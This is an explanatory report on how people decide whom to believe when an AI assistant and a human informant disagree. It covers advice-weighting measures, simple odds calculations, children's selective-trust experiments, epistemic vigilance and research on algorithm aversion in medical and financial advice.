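# How people decide between an AI assistant and a human informant when they disagree

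## The choice between two sources and how it is measured

People who use an AI assistant also get information from friends, teachers, doctors and colleagues, and sometimes the assistant and one of these people give different answers to the same question. Someone who has heard both must believe one of them, settle somewhere in between, or keep their original opinion. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study this choice as part of research on how people take advice. In this report, an informant is any source that tells a person something, such as a pharmacist, a robot or a chatbot.

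For example, a woman with a new prescription might ask a chatbot whether she can combine it with a cold remedy she has at home. The chatbot says the two are safe together, but her pharmacist says they are not. She cannot test either answer without risking harm, and she has to decide tonight.

The comparison depends on who the human is. A pharmacist has training that the woman lacks, so she is weighing an AI against an expert. If the warning came from her sister, who knows no more about medicines than she does, she would be weighing an AI against a peer. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, explain that researchers keep these comparisons separate because a peer lets them study the effect of the source without mixing in expertise or authority, while an expert sets the standard in specialised work where the quality of the decision comes first. As Logg,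 Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*, there is no clear rule for how much weight a single expert deserves, so it is hard to call a preference for the doctor over the algorithm a mistake. The leaflet in the box might also list the interaction. The woman would then have evidence she can inspect, and her decision would depend on whether she reads it, understands it and accepts it over the AI's fluent answer.

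There are four broad views of whom people believe. People may judge an AI by the cues they already use to judge other people, such as a record of right answers. Or they may side with the human, with the machine, or with whichever informant agrees with what they already thought.

### Choosing, switching and moving part of the way

The simplest way to test such views is to count the share of people who choose each source, but the timing of the choice matters a good deal. In one experiment by Logg and colleagues, participants estimated a man's weight from a photograph, then chose either an algorithm or another participant to advise them on a second estimate. Of 52 people, 39 chose the algorithm. They chose before seeing any advice, so the result shows which advisor they wanted to hear from, but not which one they would have believed if the two had given different weights.

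When a question has a fixed set of answers, researchers can count switches instead. A participant answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment in which people made 50 predictions with AI advice, recorded how often participants dropped their own answer for the AI's. It also recorded how often they switched to a correct AI answer, and how often they kept a correct answer of their own when the AI was wrong. These separate counts are essential because someone who switches in 60% of disagreements might be switching mostly when the AI is right or might be switching at random. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise counted acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, and only where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, since a person who already agrees has nothing to accept.

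Numerical answers allow a finer measure. In the judge-advisor method, which Sniezek and Buckley developed for advice between people, a participant (the judge) gives a first estimate, sees the advisor's estimate, and then gives a final one. The weight on advice is the distance the judge moved as a share of the distance to the advice:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A person who first guesses 100, hears advice of 140 and ends at 130 has moved 30 of the 40 units toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

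People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate toward an advisor's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, who moved 32% of the way toward advisors whose description suggested low quality, 37% toward neutral ones and 48% toward those that sounded good. For advice from one person picked at random, Logg and colleagues give 50% as the sensible weight, since averaging two comparable guesses cancels some of the error. A better advisor should get more weight. For example, the best weight on an AI's estimate is 80% if its typical error is half the user's, the two errors are unrelated, and neither source consistently guesses too high or too low.

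The ratio is unreliable when the first guess is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 139, hears 140 and ends at 142 gets a weight of 3, and someone who starts at 140 gets no weight because the formula divides by zero. Researchers handle these cases differently. Logg and colleagues change values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, drop cases where the first estimate equals the advice and exclude weights above 2. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, keep magnitudes up to 5 to avoid excluding people who end up more confident than the advice. They also found that an average weight can obscure the difference between deciding whether to change an answer and deciding how far to change it. The label "AI" or "human" affected whether people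 changed their answer, but those who did used the advice in much the same way under either label.

With two advisors, a single final answer is no longer enough to work out how much weight a person gave each one. Suppose the first guess is 100, an AI suggests 140, a friend suggests 80, and the final answer is 110. The person may have given the AI a weight of 0.25 and ignored the friend, or they may have given each a weight of 0.5, going up 20 for the AI and down 10 for the friend. A second question can distinguish the two cases. If the first guess is again 100 but the AI now suggests 120 and the friend 160, a person who ignores the friend ends at 105, and one who weighs both equally ends at 140.

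People's answers are noisy, so researchers need to ask many such questions, vary how far each advisor is from the first guess, and use a statistical model to find the weights that best fit the whole series. Rebholz, Biella and Hutter (2024), in *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, developed such a model to replace the simple ratio, and a poster by Rebholz (2023) applies it to people who receive several pieces of advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) uses a similar series of 32 rounds. In five of them, the experimenters place two AIs' recommendations on opposite sides of the outcome, at equal distances from it. No round pairs an AI with the human expert, who appears alone in two rounds and in no others.

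### Trust ratings and behaviour

Asking people how much they trust a source is much easier than any of these methods, and many studies measure nothing else. But people may rate one source as more trustworthy without being influenced more by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy than the human advisors (by 0.92 standard deviations) and more convincing (by 0.91). Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 after talking to nobody, and none of these differences was statistically significant. This may be partly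 because the chatbot and the humans recommended similar amounts, which gave people little reason to donate differently, however they rated the advisors. When advisors named a sum, the chatbot's averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90.

People's stated preferences for human or algorithmic forecasting advice do not predict how much that advice persuades them. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), participants preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but neither preference affected how much the advice persuaded them. They responded mainly to how far the advice was from their initial belief and how confident the advisor was compared with them. In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle consider a possible reason, which is that people assess the content of advice and its source separately. If so, a rating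 of trustworthiness would measure only how they assess the source.

Ratings and reliance can also change by different amounts after an AI makes mistakes. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026), a review of only six studies, describes an experiment in which participants' reliance on an AI fell by less than their reported trust after they saw it make errors.

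Even two measures of behaviour can conflict. In earlier studies, feedback on results turned people against algorithmic forecasts in one type of task and towards them in another. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that these studies had asked people to choose between forecasts in one type of task but had measured advice taking in the other. When Harvey and De Baets used a choice in both, the contradiction disappeared.

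### Hearing both answers, or only one

The woman at the pharmacy faces a direct conflict, in which one person hears different answers from an AI and a human and must choose between them or combine them. Most experiments with adults instead use a separate-source design, in which some participants hear only an AI, others hear only a human, and the researchers compare the two groups.

Separate-source studies can hold the advice constant and vary only its source. In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, two further groups received the same advice, 163 pounds. People who thought it came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.50, and people who thought it came from another participant gave it 0.35, so the gap reflects what they assumed about the source. The experiment does not show what either group would have done on hearing 163 from the algorithm and 190 from the participant.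 They might have split the difference in proportion to those two weights, followed the algorithm completely, or taken the disagreement as a sign that nobody knew and kept their own estimate. Participants with one advisor never face the disagreement between informants that the woman has to deal with, so these studies bear on her problem only indirectly.

Giving each participant advice from both sources does not fix this by itself. Bogert and colleagues asked people to estimate the size of crowds in photographs. In one version, each of 514 participants received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm for five photographs and advice labelled as coming from 5,000 other people for another five. Nobody saw the two sources disagree about the same photograph. The human source was also a group, which raises the separate issue of several people against one AI.

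Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) describe their study, *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, as one of the earliest to set the two sources against each other. They showed 804 people with an interest in the stock market a "BUY" from an algorithm beside a "SELL" from human analysts, or the reverse. The average intention to follow was 3.98 out of 7 for the algorithm and 3.73 for the analysts. Although nobody can act on both recommendations, people who were more willing to follow one were also more willing to follow the other, with a correlation of 0.37. The scale therefore seems to have measured a general willingness to take advice as well as any preference between the sources. Even though the sources conflicted directly, the study measured only stated intentions about an imaginary investment, not behaviour.

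### What a well-informed user would conclude

Calling a choice mistaken requires some idea of the right one. For yes-or-no questions there is a simple standard. Let a be the share of such questions that the AI gets right, and h the share that the human gets right. Suppose that the user had no leaning either way beforehand, that the AI and the human err independently, and that each is equally accurate whether the true answer is yes or no. When they disagree, either the AI is right and the human wrong, with probability a × (1 − h), or the human is right and the AI wrong, with probability (1 − a) × h. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the AI is right:

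odds for the AI = [a / (1 − a)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)]

If an AI is right 85% of the time and a human 70% of the time, they will disagree on about 360 questions in 1,000. The AI is right on 255 of those and the human on 105, so the AI has a 71% chance of being right when they disagree. An objection from a moderately reliable person should therefore lower the user's confidence in the AI considerably, from 85% to 71%. If the AI is right 60% of the time and the human 80%, the AI's chance of being right in a disagreement is 27%.

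This result depends on whether the AI and the human make their errors independently. If both have picked up the same errors, those errors never show up as disagreements. Suppose that in the first example both are wrong on 100 questions in 1,000, rather than the 45 that independence would imply. The AI is then right in 200 of the 250 remaining disagreements, or 80%.

The calculation accounts for the user's own opinion by also multiplying by the odds they gave the AI's answer before hearing either informant. If the woman was already 80% sure that the medicines should not be mixed, she gave the chatbot's answer odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying 2.43 by these odds gives 0.61, which lowers the chatbot's chance of being right from 71% to 38%. This is valid as long as her opinion is based on something other than the two answers. If she formed it after talking to the same pharmacist last week, the calculation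 counts the pharmacist's opinion twice.

People do not seem to use their prior beliefs as the odds rule requires, at least with a single AI advisor. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process, here the hidden process behind a recommendation), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 people, who judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, both before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. Under the odds rule, a recommendation from an AI that is right 85% of the time should move an undecided person from 50% to 85%, but someone who starts at 2% only to about 10%. Participants instead moved further when the AI contradicted a near-certain belief than when they had been unsure, even in the group given details of the AI's accuracy.

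The odds also don't reflect how serious a mistake would be. A 71% chance that the medicines are safe together still leaves a 29% chance that they aren't. A woman who can easily do without the cold remedy therefore has good reason to follow the pharmacist's advice, even if she thinks the chatbot is more likely to be right.

Finally, a and h must be accuracies on the kind of question being asked. Accuracy varies even between simple tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues told participants that the advice they received was 80% accurate on each of four tasks, but its expected accuracy ranged from 73.4% for guessing incomes from census data to 80.5% for recognising cities in photographs. Larger differences can change which source a user should believe. If a chatbot is right on 85% of medical questions overall but only 65% of those about drug interactions, it has a 44% chance of being right when it disagrees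 with a human who is right on 70% of the interaction questions. A user who relies on the chatbot's overall accuracy will believe the less accurate source.

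## The view that people judge an AI by the cues they use on other people

According to the first of the four views, people judge an AI by the cues they already use when other people contradict one another. They consider how often an informant has been right, how sure it sounds, whether others agree with it and whether it seems to mean them well. They would therefore believe a chatbot as readily as a person with the same record and manner. Knowing that it is a machine would matter only if that changed how they judged it on these cues.

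### Why people would need such checks

The theory behind this view comes from Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), who argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They reason that listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener, which a falsehood may do as well as the truth. If people could not tell when to believe each other, they would soon stop benefiting from listening. Since people rely on communication all the time and mostly benefit from it, the researchers conclude that the ability to communicate and the ability to check what others say must have evolved together.

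Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of the paper's authors, developed this argument in the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) and explained it in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to show them where something is, because they live among animals they have little reason to trust. Humans accept far more information from each other, and Mercier thinks they can do so safely because they check it. He therefore prefers the term "open vigilance". He also thinks people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. For example, people who believe an election was stolen have usually heard the correct version and dismissed it.

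Some of the checks are on the source, who Sperber and colleagues say must be competent and benevolent to be reliable, meaning that they have genuine information and intend to share it. Other checks are on the content of the claim. These take little extra effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind, which exposes any contradiction. How the listener responds to a contradiction depends on how confident they are in the source and in their own belief. They can dismiss a drunk who reports a white elephant around the corner. If they had guessed that Gil was in his early twenties, they will believe him when he says he is 29. But if they are confident in both the source and their own belief, they have to revise one of the two, and choosing which usually takes conscious thought. The woman with the new prescription faces much the same choice if she trusts both her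 chatbot and her pharmacist.

### Two informants and an unfamiliar object

Most of the evidence on how people check sources comes from children aged three to six. It is relevant to how adults treat chatbots because it shows that people start judging informants by their record very early, well before they could know much about how any machine works. Psychologists call this selective trust, which means accepting new claims from some informants and not others because of cues about each.

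Researchers who hold this view usually test it with one task. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007), a child watches a film of two women in differently coloured shirts. A man puts a familiar object on the table, such as a brush, and asks each woman what it is. One says it is a brush and the other says it is a plate. After four familiar objects, the man brings out something the child cannot name, such as the plastic flapper from a toilet. The experimenter asks which woman the child would like to ask about it. One woman then calls it a "fep", the other calls it a "riff", and the child says which name is right. Nothing about the object favours either word, so a child who keeps siding with the woman who recognised the brush must be using that woman's record. The two informants contradict each other directly, although both are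 human.

Koenig, Clément and Harris (2004), in *Trust in Testimony*, had already found selective trust in 3- and 4-year-olds who could consistently say which informant was reliable or unreliable. But one of their informants was accurate and the other was not, and real informants are rarely so easy to sort. Pasquini and colleagues wanted to know how children keep score when both sources make mistakes. A child might trust anyone who has ever been right, distrust anyone who has ever been wrong, or compare how often each has been wrong. These rules lead to different choices once the women's accuracy varies:

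| Accuracy of the two women | Trust anyone ever right | Distrust anyone ever wrong | Compare error rates | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | Better woman | Better woman | Better woman | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | No preference | Better woman | Better woman | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | Better woman | No preference | Better woman | 50% | 80% |
| 75% and 25% | No preference | No preference | Better woman | No clear preference | Better woman |

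The percentages are the share of new names on which children sided with the more accurate woman, where guessing would give 50%. The last row comes from a second experiment with 22 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds, and the other rows come from a first experiment with 20 children of each age. The 3-year-olds distrusted anyone who had made a single mistake. When both women had made mistakes and the experimenter asked which one was "not very good" at answering, some of the 3-year-olds said both. The 4-year-olds compared error rates, although in the hardest condition they did so only when accepting names, not when choosing whom to ask.

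Tracking how often someone is right does not seem to require much insight into other minds. Eighteen children failed every question on a standard test of whether they understood that people can hold false beliefs. They still averaged 7 out of 10 when one woman was always right and the other always wrong, where guessing would average 5. This makes it easier to extend the view to AI, since a user could count a chatbot's errors without deciding whether it has beliefs.

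Another explanation is that children pay more attention to the accurate speaker, whose words match what they see, and so learn her new word better. Schütte, Mani and Behne (2020), in *Retrospective inferences in selective trust*, tested this by reversing the order. Forty-two 5-year-olds first heard two women use the word "Mido" for different objects, and only afterwards saw one of the women call a baby a car and an apple a house. When asked which object was the Mido, 69% chose the reliable woman's object, and 74% did so when the objects appeared again without the speakers. Of the 29 children who chose her object the first time, 16 gave her reliability as the reason. Attention cannot easily explain this, because the children had heard both claims before they knew who was reliable. If adults do the same with chatbots, seeing one make a mistake should also make them doubt its earlier answers.

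The basic finding is well established. *How Children Learn from Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers with 6,525 participants and found selective word learning even in the youngest samples. But the task makes it unusually easy to tell who is more accurate. Calling a brush a plate is an obvious mistake, and the two women's accuracy always differs by at least 50 percentage points. Suppose instead that a user watches an AI that is right 85% of the time and a friend who is right 70% of the time answer the same four questions, with independent errors. After four questions, the AI will be ahead only 53% of the time, the two will be tied 30% of the time, and the friend will be ahead 16% of the time. A user who relied on such a short record would quite often follow the less accurate source.

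### Confidence, agreement and goodwill

People often have no record of an informant's answers, or no way to check them, so they use other cues, such as how sure the informant sounds. In an experiment by Baer, Engelmann and Kidd, which Dolan (2025) describes in *Children begin weighing confidence in others' opinions by age 8, study suggests*, 92 children aged 5 to 10 played detectives looking for a monster criminal. They saw four suspects that differed in features such as the number of spots, and heard two witnesses who sounded either sure or unsure. When the witnesses disagreed, children of all ages tended to believe the more confident one. When the two were equally confident, children from about age 8 often chose a suspect whom neither had named but who fell between the two, such as one with 6 spots when the witnesses had described 4 and 8. Younger children had no strong preference for the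 middle. The older children's choices resembled the averaging that researchers measure in adults who take advice, which a task with only two permitted answers could not have revealed.

Confidence is a good guide only if informants sound surer when they are more likely to be right. Tenney and colleagues (2011) examined whether people notice this match, called calibration. Adults gave less credit to informants whose confidence had not matched their accuracy. Children aged 5 and 6 used confidence and accuracy as cues, but not the relation between them. Adults used calibration less well when they had to do another task at the same time, so using it seems to take effort. It is less clear what children think a confident tone means. In a dissertation on whether they read it as a sign of knowledge or as a social trait, Juteau (2025) notes that very few studies have examined the question.

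People can also judge informants by whether they agree with each other, even without knowing any of the answers. In the first of two experiments in *Going With the Flow* (Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris, 2009), sixteen 3-year-olds and sixteen 4-year-olds watched four women respond to requests such as "Show me the modi". Three women pointed to one unfamiliar object and the fourth pointed to another. The 3-year-olds sided with the majority on about 2.7 of the four trials and the 4-year-olds on about 2.8, where guessing among the three objects would give 1.3. Two women from the majority then left. The remaining one and the dissenter gave different names for new objects. The 3-year-olds favoured the woman from the majority on 6.75 of 11 questions and the 4-year-olds on 7, where guessing would give 5.5.

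Perhaps the children had only looked longer at the object with more hands pointing at it. In the second experiment, the dissenter therefore faced a majority of two and pointed with both hands. The results were similar. The later preference was modest in both experiments, but it is striking that it appeared at all, because the children had never seen either woman proved right or wrong. A single disagreement with the group was enough to make them trust the dissenter somewhat less on other questions. Faculti's *Children lose trust in a consensus composed of outgroup members* describes the preference for a consensus in 136 European American and Taiwanese children aged 4 to 7, so it is not limited to American children.

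People may also go along with a consensus to fit in, whether or not they believe it. Kim and Spelke (2020) note in *Learning from multiple informants* that consensus has social as well as epistemic value, and that children conform less when they answer in private. A person alone with a chatbot feels less pressure to fit in, so experiments in which children answer in front of others may exaggerate how much agreement influences people using a chatbot.

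The last cue is benevolence, the informant's perceived goodwill toward the listener. Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found that 3-year-olds prefer a benevolent speaker to a malevolent one. Children of this age judge a speaker's character by what others tell them as well as by what they have seen. They can't work out that a liar's statement is false until about four, and they keep getting better at recognising an intention to deceive until about six. A 3-year-old may therefore avoid a malevolent informant without understanding that the informant's answer is likely to be untrue.

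### When the cues conflict

To predict whom people believe when cues conflict, this view must specify which cue counts for more. For example, a knowledgeable but curt pharmacist may disagree with a pleasant but mistaken chatbot. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies containing 88 experiments with 3- to 6-year-olds. Knowledge and positive social traits each had a medium to large effect on whom children trusted when they varied separately. When the more knowledgeable informant had negative social traits, 3-year-olds did not reliably prefer that informant, but children aged 4 to 6 consistently did.

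Manners still matter to children after age four. In *Epistemic or interpersonal?*, a study of 134 children aged 5 to 7, an informant's meanness weakened 5-year-olds' trust in what the informant knew. The 7-year-olds were better at choosing an informant to suit the task. Accuracy seems to outweigh other social cues in a similar way. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Choosing your informant*, found that 3- to 5-year-olds at first trusted a familiar teacher over an unfamiliar one, but preschoolers can drop such a preference once the familiar person proves less accurate. When Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris (2013) varied two speakers' accents and accuracy, 4-year-olds believed the more accurate speaker regardless of her accent.

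Children begin to favor accuracy over consensus somewhat later. According to *Preschoolers' Selective Trust Characteristics of Knowledge in Different Domains* (2020), 4-year-olds follow the consensus when it conflicts with an informant's record of accuracy, and 6-year-olds follow the record. Five-year-olds follow the record when learning conventional knowledge but show no clear preference when learning about the social world. Accuracy therefore gains weight with age against both niceness and consensus. If that continues into adulthood, adults should rely more on a chatbot's record than on its niceness, but experiments that stop at age seven cannot establish this.

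The cues also influence one another. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) note that young children expect nice people to be knowledgeable and knowledgeable people to be nice. Yet when one person is good at naming toys and another is good at fixing them, the same children go to the first for a name and the second for a repair. An adult with a similar tendency might take a chatbot's friendliness as a sign that it knows about medicines, but still prefer to ask a pharmacist about doses.

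All this probably doesn't come from a single ability. In *Savvy or haphazard?*, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues gave 176 children aged 3 to 6 several selective-learning tasks based on different cues. Children who did well on one task were mostly no better than others on the rest. This would be a serious problem for a theory of one general faculty of vigilance, but it is compatible with Sperber and colleagues' proposal of separate mechanisms, which could well develop at different rates. The tasks may also be too noisy to measure differences between individual children. But if the abilities are separate, someone who is good at spotting an AI's factual errors may still be poor at noticing that its confidence is an unreliable guide to its accuracy.

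### Do people simply believe what they hear?

The main objection is that people accept what others tell them and examine it only when something prompts them to. The philosopher Thomas Reid held in 1764 that humans are naturally disposed to believe one another, and the psychologist Daniel Gilbert later found experimental support for a similar idea. Gilbert and colleagues gave people supposed facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. People who were distracted when the signal appeared tended to remember false statements as true. This is what one would expect if people accept a statement first and need extra effort to reject it.

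Jaswal and colleagues (2010) found that 3-year-olds kept trusting what an adult told them even after it had repeatedly proved false. The adult either told the children that a sticker was somewhere it wasn't or marked the wrong place with an arrow. At first all the children looked in the wrong place. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to look elsewhere, but those who heard the adult's claim kept believing it.

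The standard two-informant task can hide such a bias, because children who hear two conflicting names cannot accept both. In *The quest for truth*, St. Pierre, White and colleagues (2025) instead had 144 children aged 5 to 7 each hear a surprising claim from one person with a local or foreign accent. Almost all accepted it at first. The accent made a difference only later, when the children could test the claim themselves and then say again whether they believed it.

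Sperber and colleagues reply that Gilbert's participants had no reason to care whether a Monishna was a star, since nothing follows from learning that it is not. Learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false, however, has many implications. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) repeated the experiment with statements whose falsity could matter in this way, they no longer found automatic acceptance. Sperber and colleagues add that vigilance rules out only blind trust, so people can trust others while remaining vigilant. People walking through a crowd trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also watch, mostly without noticing, for the occasional person who might. A tendency to accept what others say is also reasonable if most of what they say is honest.

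Children resist some false claims, especially about things they can see. They often reject an adult's wrong name for an object, but may defer if the adult seems to know the name sounds odd (Corriveau and Harris, 2010). Jaswal (2004) found that 4-year-olds deferred as much as younger children when the speaker began, "You're not going to believe this, but this is actually a bird". This opening makes a slip of the tongue less likely, which gives children some reason to listen, though a liar could use the same words.

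The reply fits older children and adults better than the 3-year-olds who kept looking in the wrong place. Even if the reply is right, someone who hears only one source will usually believe it, whereas a listener whose sources conflict cannot accept both answers. The view is therefore easier to defend for the woman who has heard from both her pharmacist and her chatbot than for someone who has asked only the chatbot.

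### What the view predicts about AI

If an AI is just one more informant, people should rely on it according to its accuracy. People who have seen a chatbot and a friend do equally well on the same kind of question should trust them equally, and if one starts making more mistakes, they should shift toward the other, whichever is the machine. Early results with children give this prediction mixed support. Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues (2020), in *Shall I Trust You?*, found that 94 children aged 3 to 9 trusted a human and a robot about equally overall in a guessing game. In *Living in a digital ecology*, however, 3- and 4-year-olds lost trust in inaccurate machines but not in inaccurate people.

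The view also predicts that an AI that sounds certain will be persuasive at first but will lose more credibility for a mistake than one that had admitted doubt. The larger loss depends on users finding out about the mistake and having enough attention to spare to connect it with how certain the AI had sounded. Going by Tenney's results, people who are doing something else at the same time may well miss the connection.

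Even a vigilant person can be misled when a cue is no longer reliable. In Mercier's example, wild dogs can take a gazelle's jumping on the spot as a sign of fitness because a sick or injured gazelle could not do it. Fluent, detailed explanations have been a somewhat similar sign of knowledge among people, since someone who knows nothing about drug interactions would struggle to give one. A chatbot can produce such explanations whether it is right or wrong. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that its confident prose therefore reads as trustworthy in either case. Reputation is also a weaker safeguard with chatbots. A person who repeatedly misleads the same people risks losing their trust and company, while a chatbot has no such personal stake, even if the firm behind it does. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, likewise thinks that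 chatbots pose a new challenge for the strategies people use with familiar sources.

The view is therefore compatible with people trusting chatbots too much, at least until they have seen enough mistakes. It cannot easily explain a preference for the human or the machine that persists when both have the same record, sound equally sure, have the same support from others and seem equally well-meaning. If the woman's chatbot was just as certain about her last prescription but was wrong, while her pharmacist was right, the view predicts that she will now believe the pharmacist, or the chatbot if their records were reversed.

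## The view that people side with the human

On the second view, the woman would lean toward the pharmacist even if the chatbot had an identical record. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to rely less on a machine than on a human who is no more accurate. It puzzled researchers long before chatbots existed. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) recounts that Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies in 1954, on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that formulas did better than human judges. A later analysis of 136 studies found that formulas outperformed humans by 10% on average. Many people still preferred the human. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting, although those that did made fewer errors.

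Between 2015 and 2019, researchers proposed three explanations for why people side with the human: they forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's, they think a machine overlooks what is unique about them, and they think it is unsuited to matters of feeling or taste. The machines in these researchers' experiments were mostly statistical models and automated services, not assistants that could explain an answer in conversation.

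### Less forgiveness for a machine's mistakes

In the first of five studies, Dietvorst and colleagues had 361 people play admissions officers and predict how well real MBA students had done. Participants and a statistical model used the same eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and interview quality. Some participants first went through 15 practice cases and saw how accurate their own forecasts, the model's, or both had been, while others saw no results. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

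People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. In two of the other studies, participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Their error was nearly twice the model's, but seeing the model perform still made them less likely to bet on it. Across all five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model's results and the human's had seen the model do better.

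The aversion came from watching the model make mistakes, not from a general prejudice against machines. In the first study, participants who had seen no results were more confident in the model than in themselves, at 3.04 against 2.70 on a five-point scale. Among those who had seen only the model's results, confidence in the model was 2.49.

In four of the five studies, participants chose between the model and their own judgement. In the other, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant's forecasts, which is closer to a choice between two informants. Seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it by about 0.4 points, while seeing the other person's results lowered confidence in that person by about 0.2, although the person's errors were larger. People also seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves, so part of the original aversion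 to the model may have been attachment to their own judgement. Across the studies, though, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

There are several possible explanations for why people hold a mistake against a machine more than against a human. Dietvorst and colleagues compare drivers who shrug off their own bad choice of route with drivers who stop trusting a GPS after the same mistake. Earlier writers had suggested that people want perfect forecasts, or that they expect humans, but not algorithms, to learn from experience. Another possibility is that people's opinions of other humans are steadier. eLife's *Reliable sources*, a summary of work by Trudel and colleagues, describes participants who revised their view of a human advisor less after contrary evidence than their view of an inanimate object. Their judgements of the object depended more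 on its recent performance. If people treat a chatbot like an object, they should lose trust in it faster than in a pharmacist, but also regain that trust faster.

### What people think machines cannot do

Some people avoid the machine before they have seen it do anything. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered people a free health assessment. 40% signed up when a human would carry it out, and 26% did when a computer would. The researchers attribute this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", a worry that a machine is less able than a human to account for someone's particular characteristics and circumstances.

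Later studies by Longoni and colleagues support this explanation fairly well. People who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when the AI only supported a human's decision, or when the patient was somebody else. The last result is the strongest evidence, since a general dislike of medical machines should extend to other people's care.

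The worry can also be reasonable, because a pharmacist who has served the woman for years may know about her kidney trouble, whereas the chatbot has only what she has told it. Her preference is a bias only if she keeps it when both have the same information about her.

Longoni and colleagues originally wrote that participants resisted medical AI even when it performed better than a human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider...*, disputed this using the same data. In three of the studies, people compared a human provider with an AI for skin-cancer screening, emergency triage or implanting a pacemaker. They used a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher numbers favoured the AI. Whenever the AI had the better record, the average was between 4.64 and 5.97. People therefore preferred the better AI to the worse human, but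 by less than they preferred a better human to a worse one.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process*, replied that they had never meant that people always reject AI, and that accuracy and price can outweigh the resistance. In one of their studies, whether the provider was human mattered slightly more than accuracy, but accuracy ranged only from 81% to 87%. A wider range would probably have made accuracy matter more. On this evidence, people tend to prefer a human provider, but a good enough record can overcome their resistance to AI.

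The strength of people's aversion to algorithms also depends on the task. Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. In *Let the Machine Decide*, the same researchers explain that people credit machines with logic but not with emotion or intuition, and so expect them to do badly at tasks humans approach by feel. However, people can be persuaded to see a task as more objective. Boston University's summary of the research, also titled *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, describes two Facebook advertisements for an algorithm's dating advice. More people clicked on the one that claimed objective, quantifiable data was the best way to choose whom to date. Clicking on an advertisement is not the same as taking the advice, but the result suggests that the aversion depends partly on how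 people see the task.

This explanation may also apply better to choosing a source than to judging an answer. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had produced the answers. Participants did not systematically favour the human answers.

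### Medical and financial advice since chatbots

People still say they prefer doctors, even now that chatbots are available. Kirchberger (2026), in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, asked 524 American adults which approach to a complex diagnosis they would trust most. Of these, 62.8% chose a doctor relying on expertise alone, 26.7% chose a doctor who used AI to confirm the diagnosis, and 7.8% chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor reviewed. The sample was not representative (about two-thirds were men), and people with an illness may answer differently. The review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* covers nine studies of such preferences, in which most patients wanted a doctor who used AI. In one study, 83% of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening over screening by a doctor alone or an AI alone.

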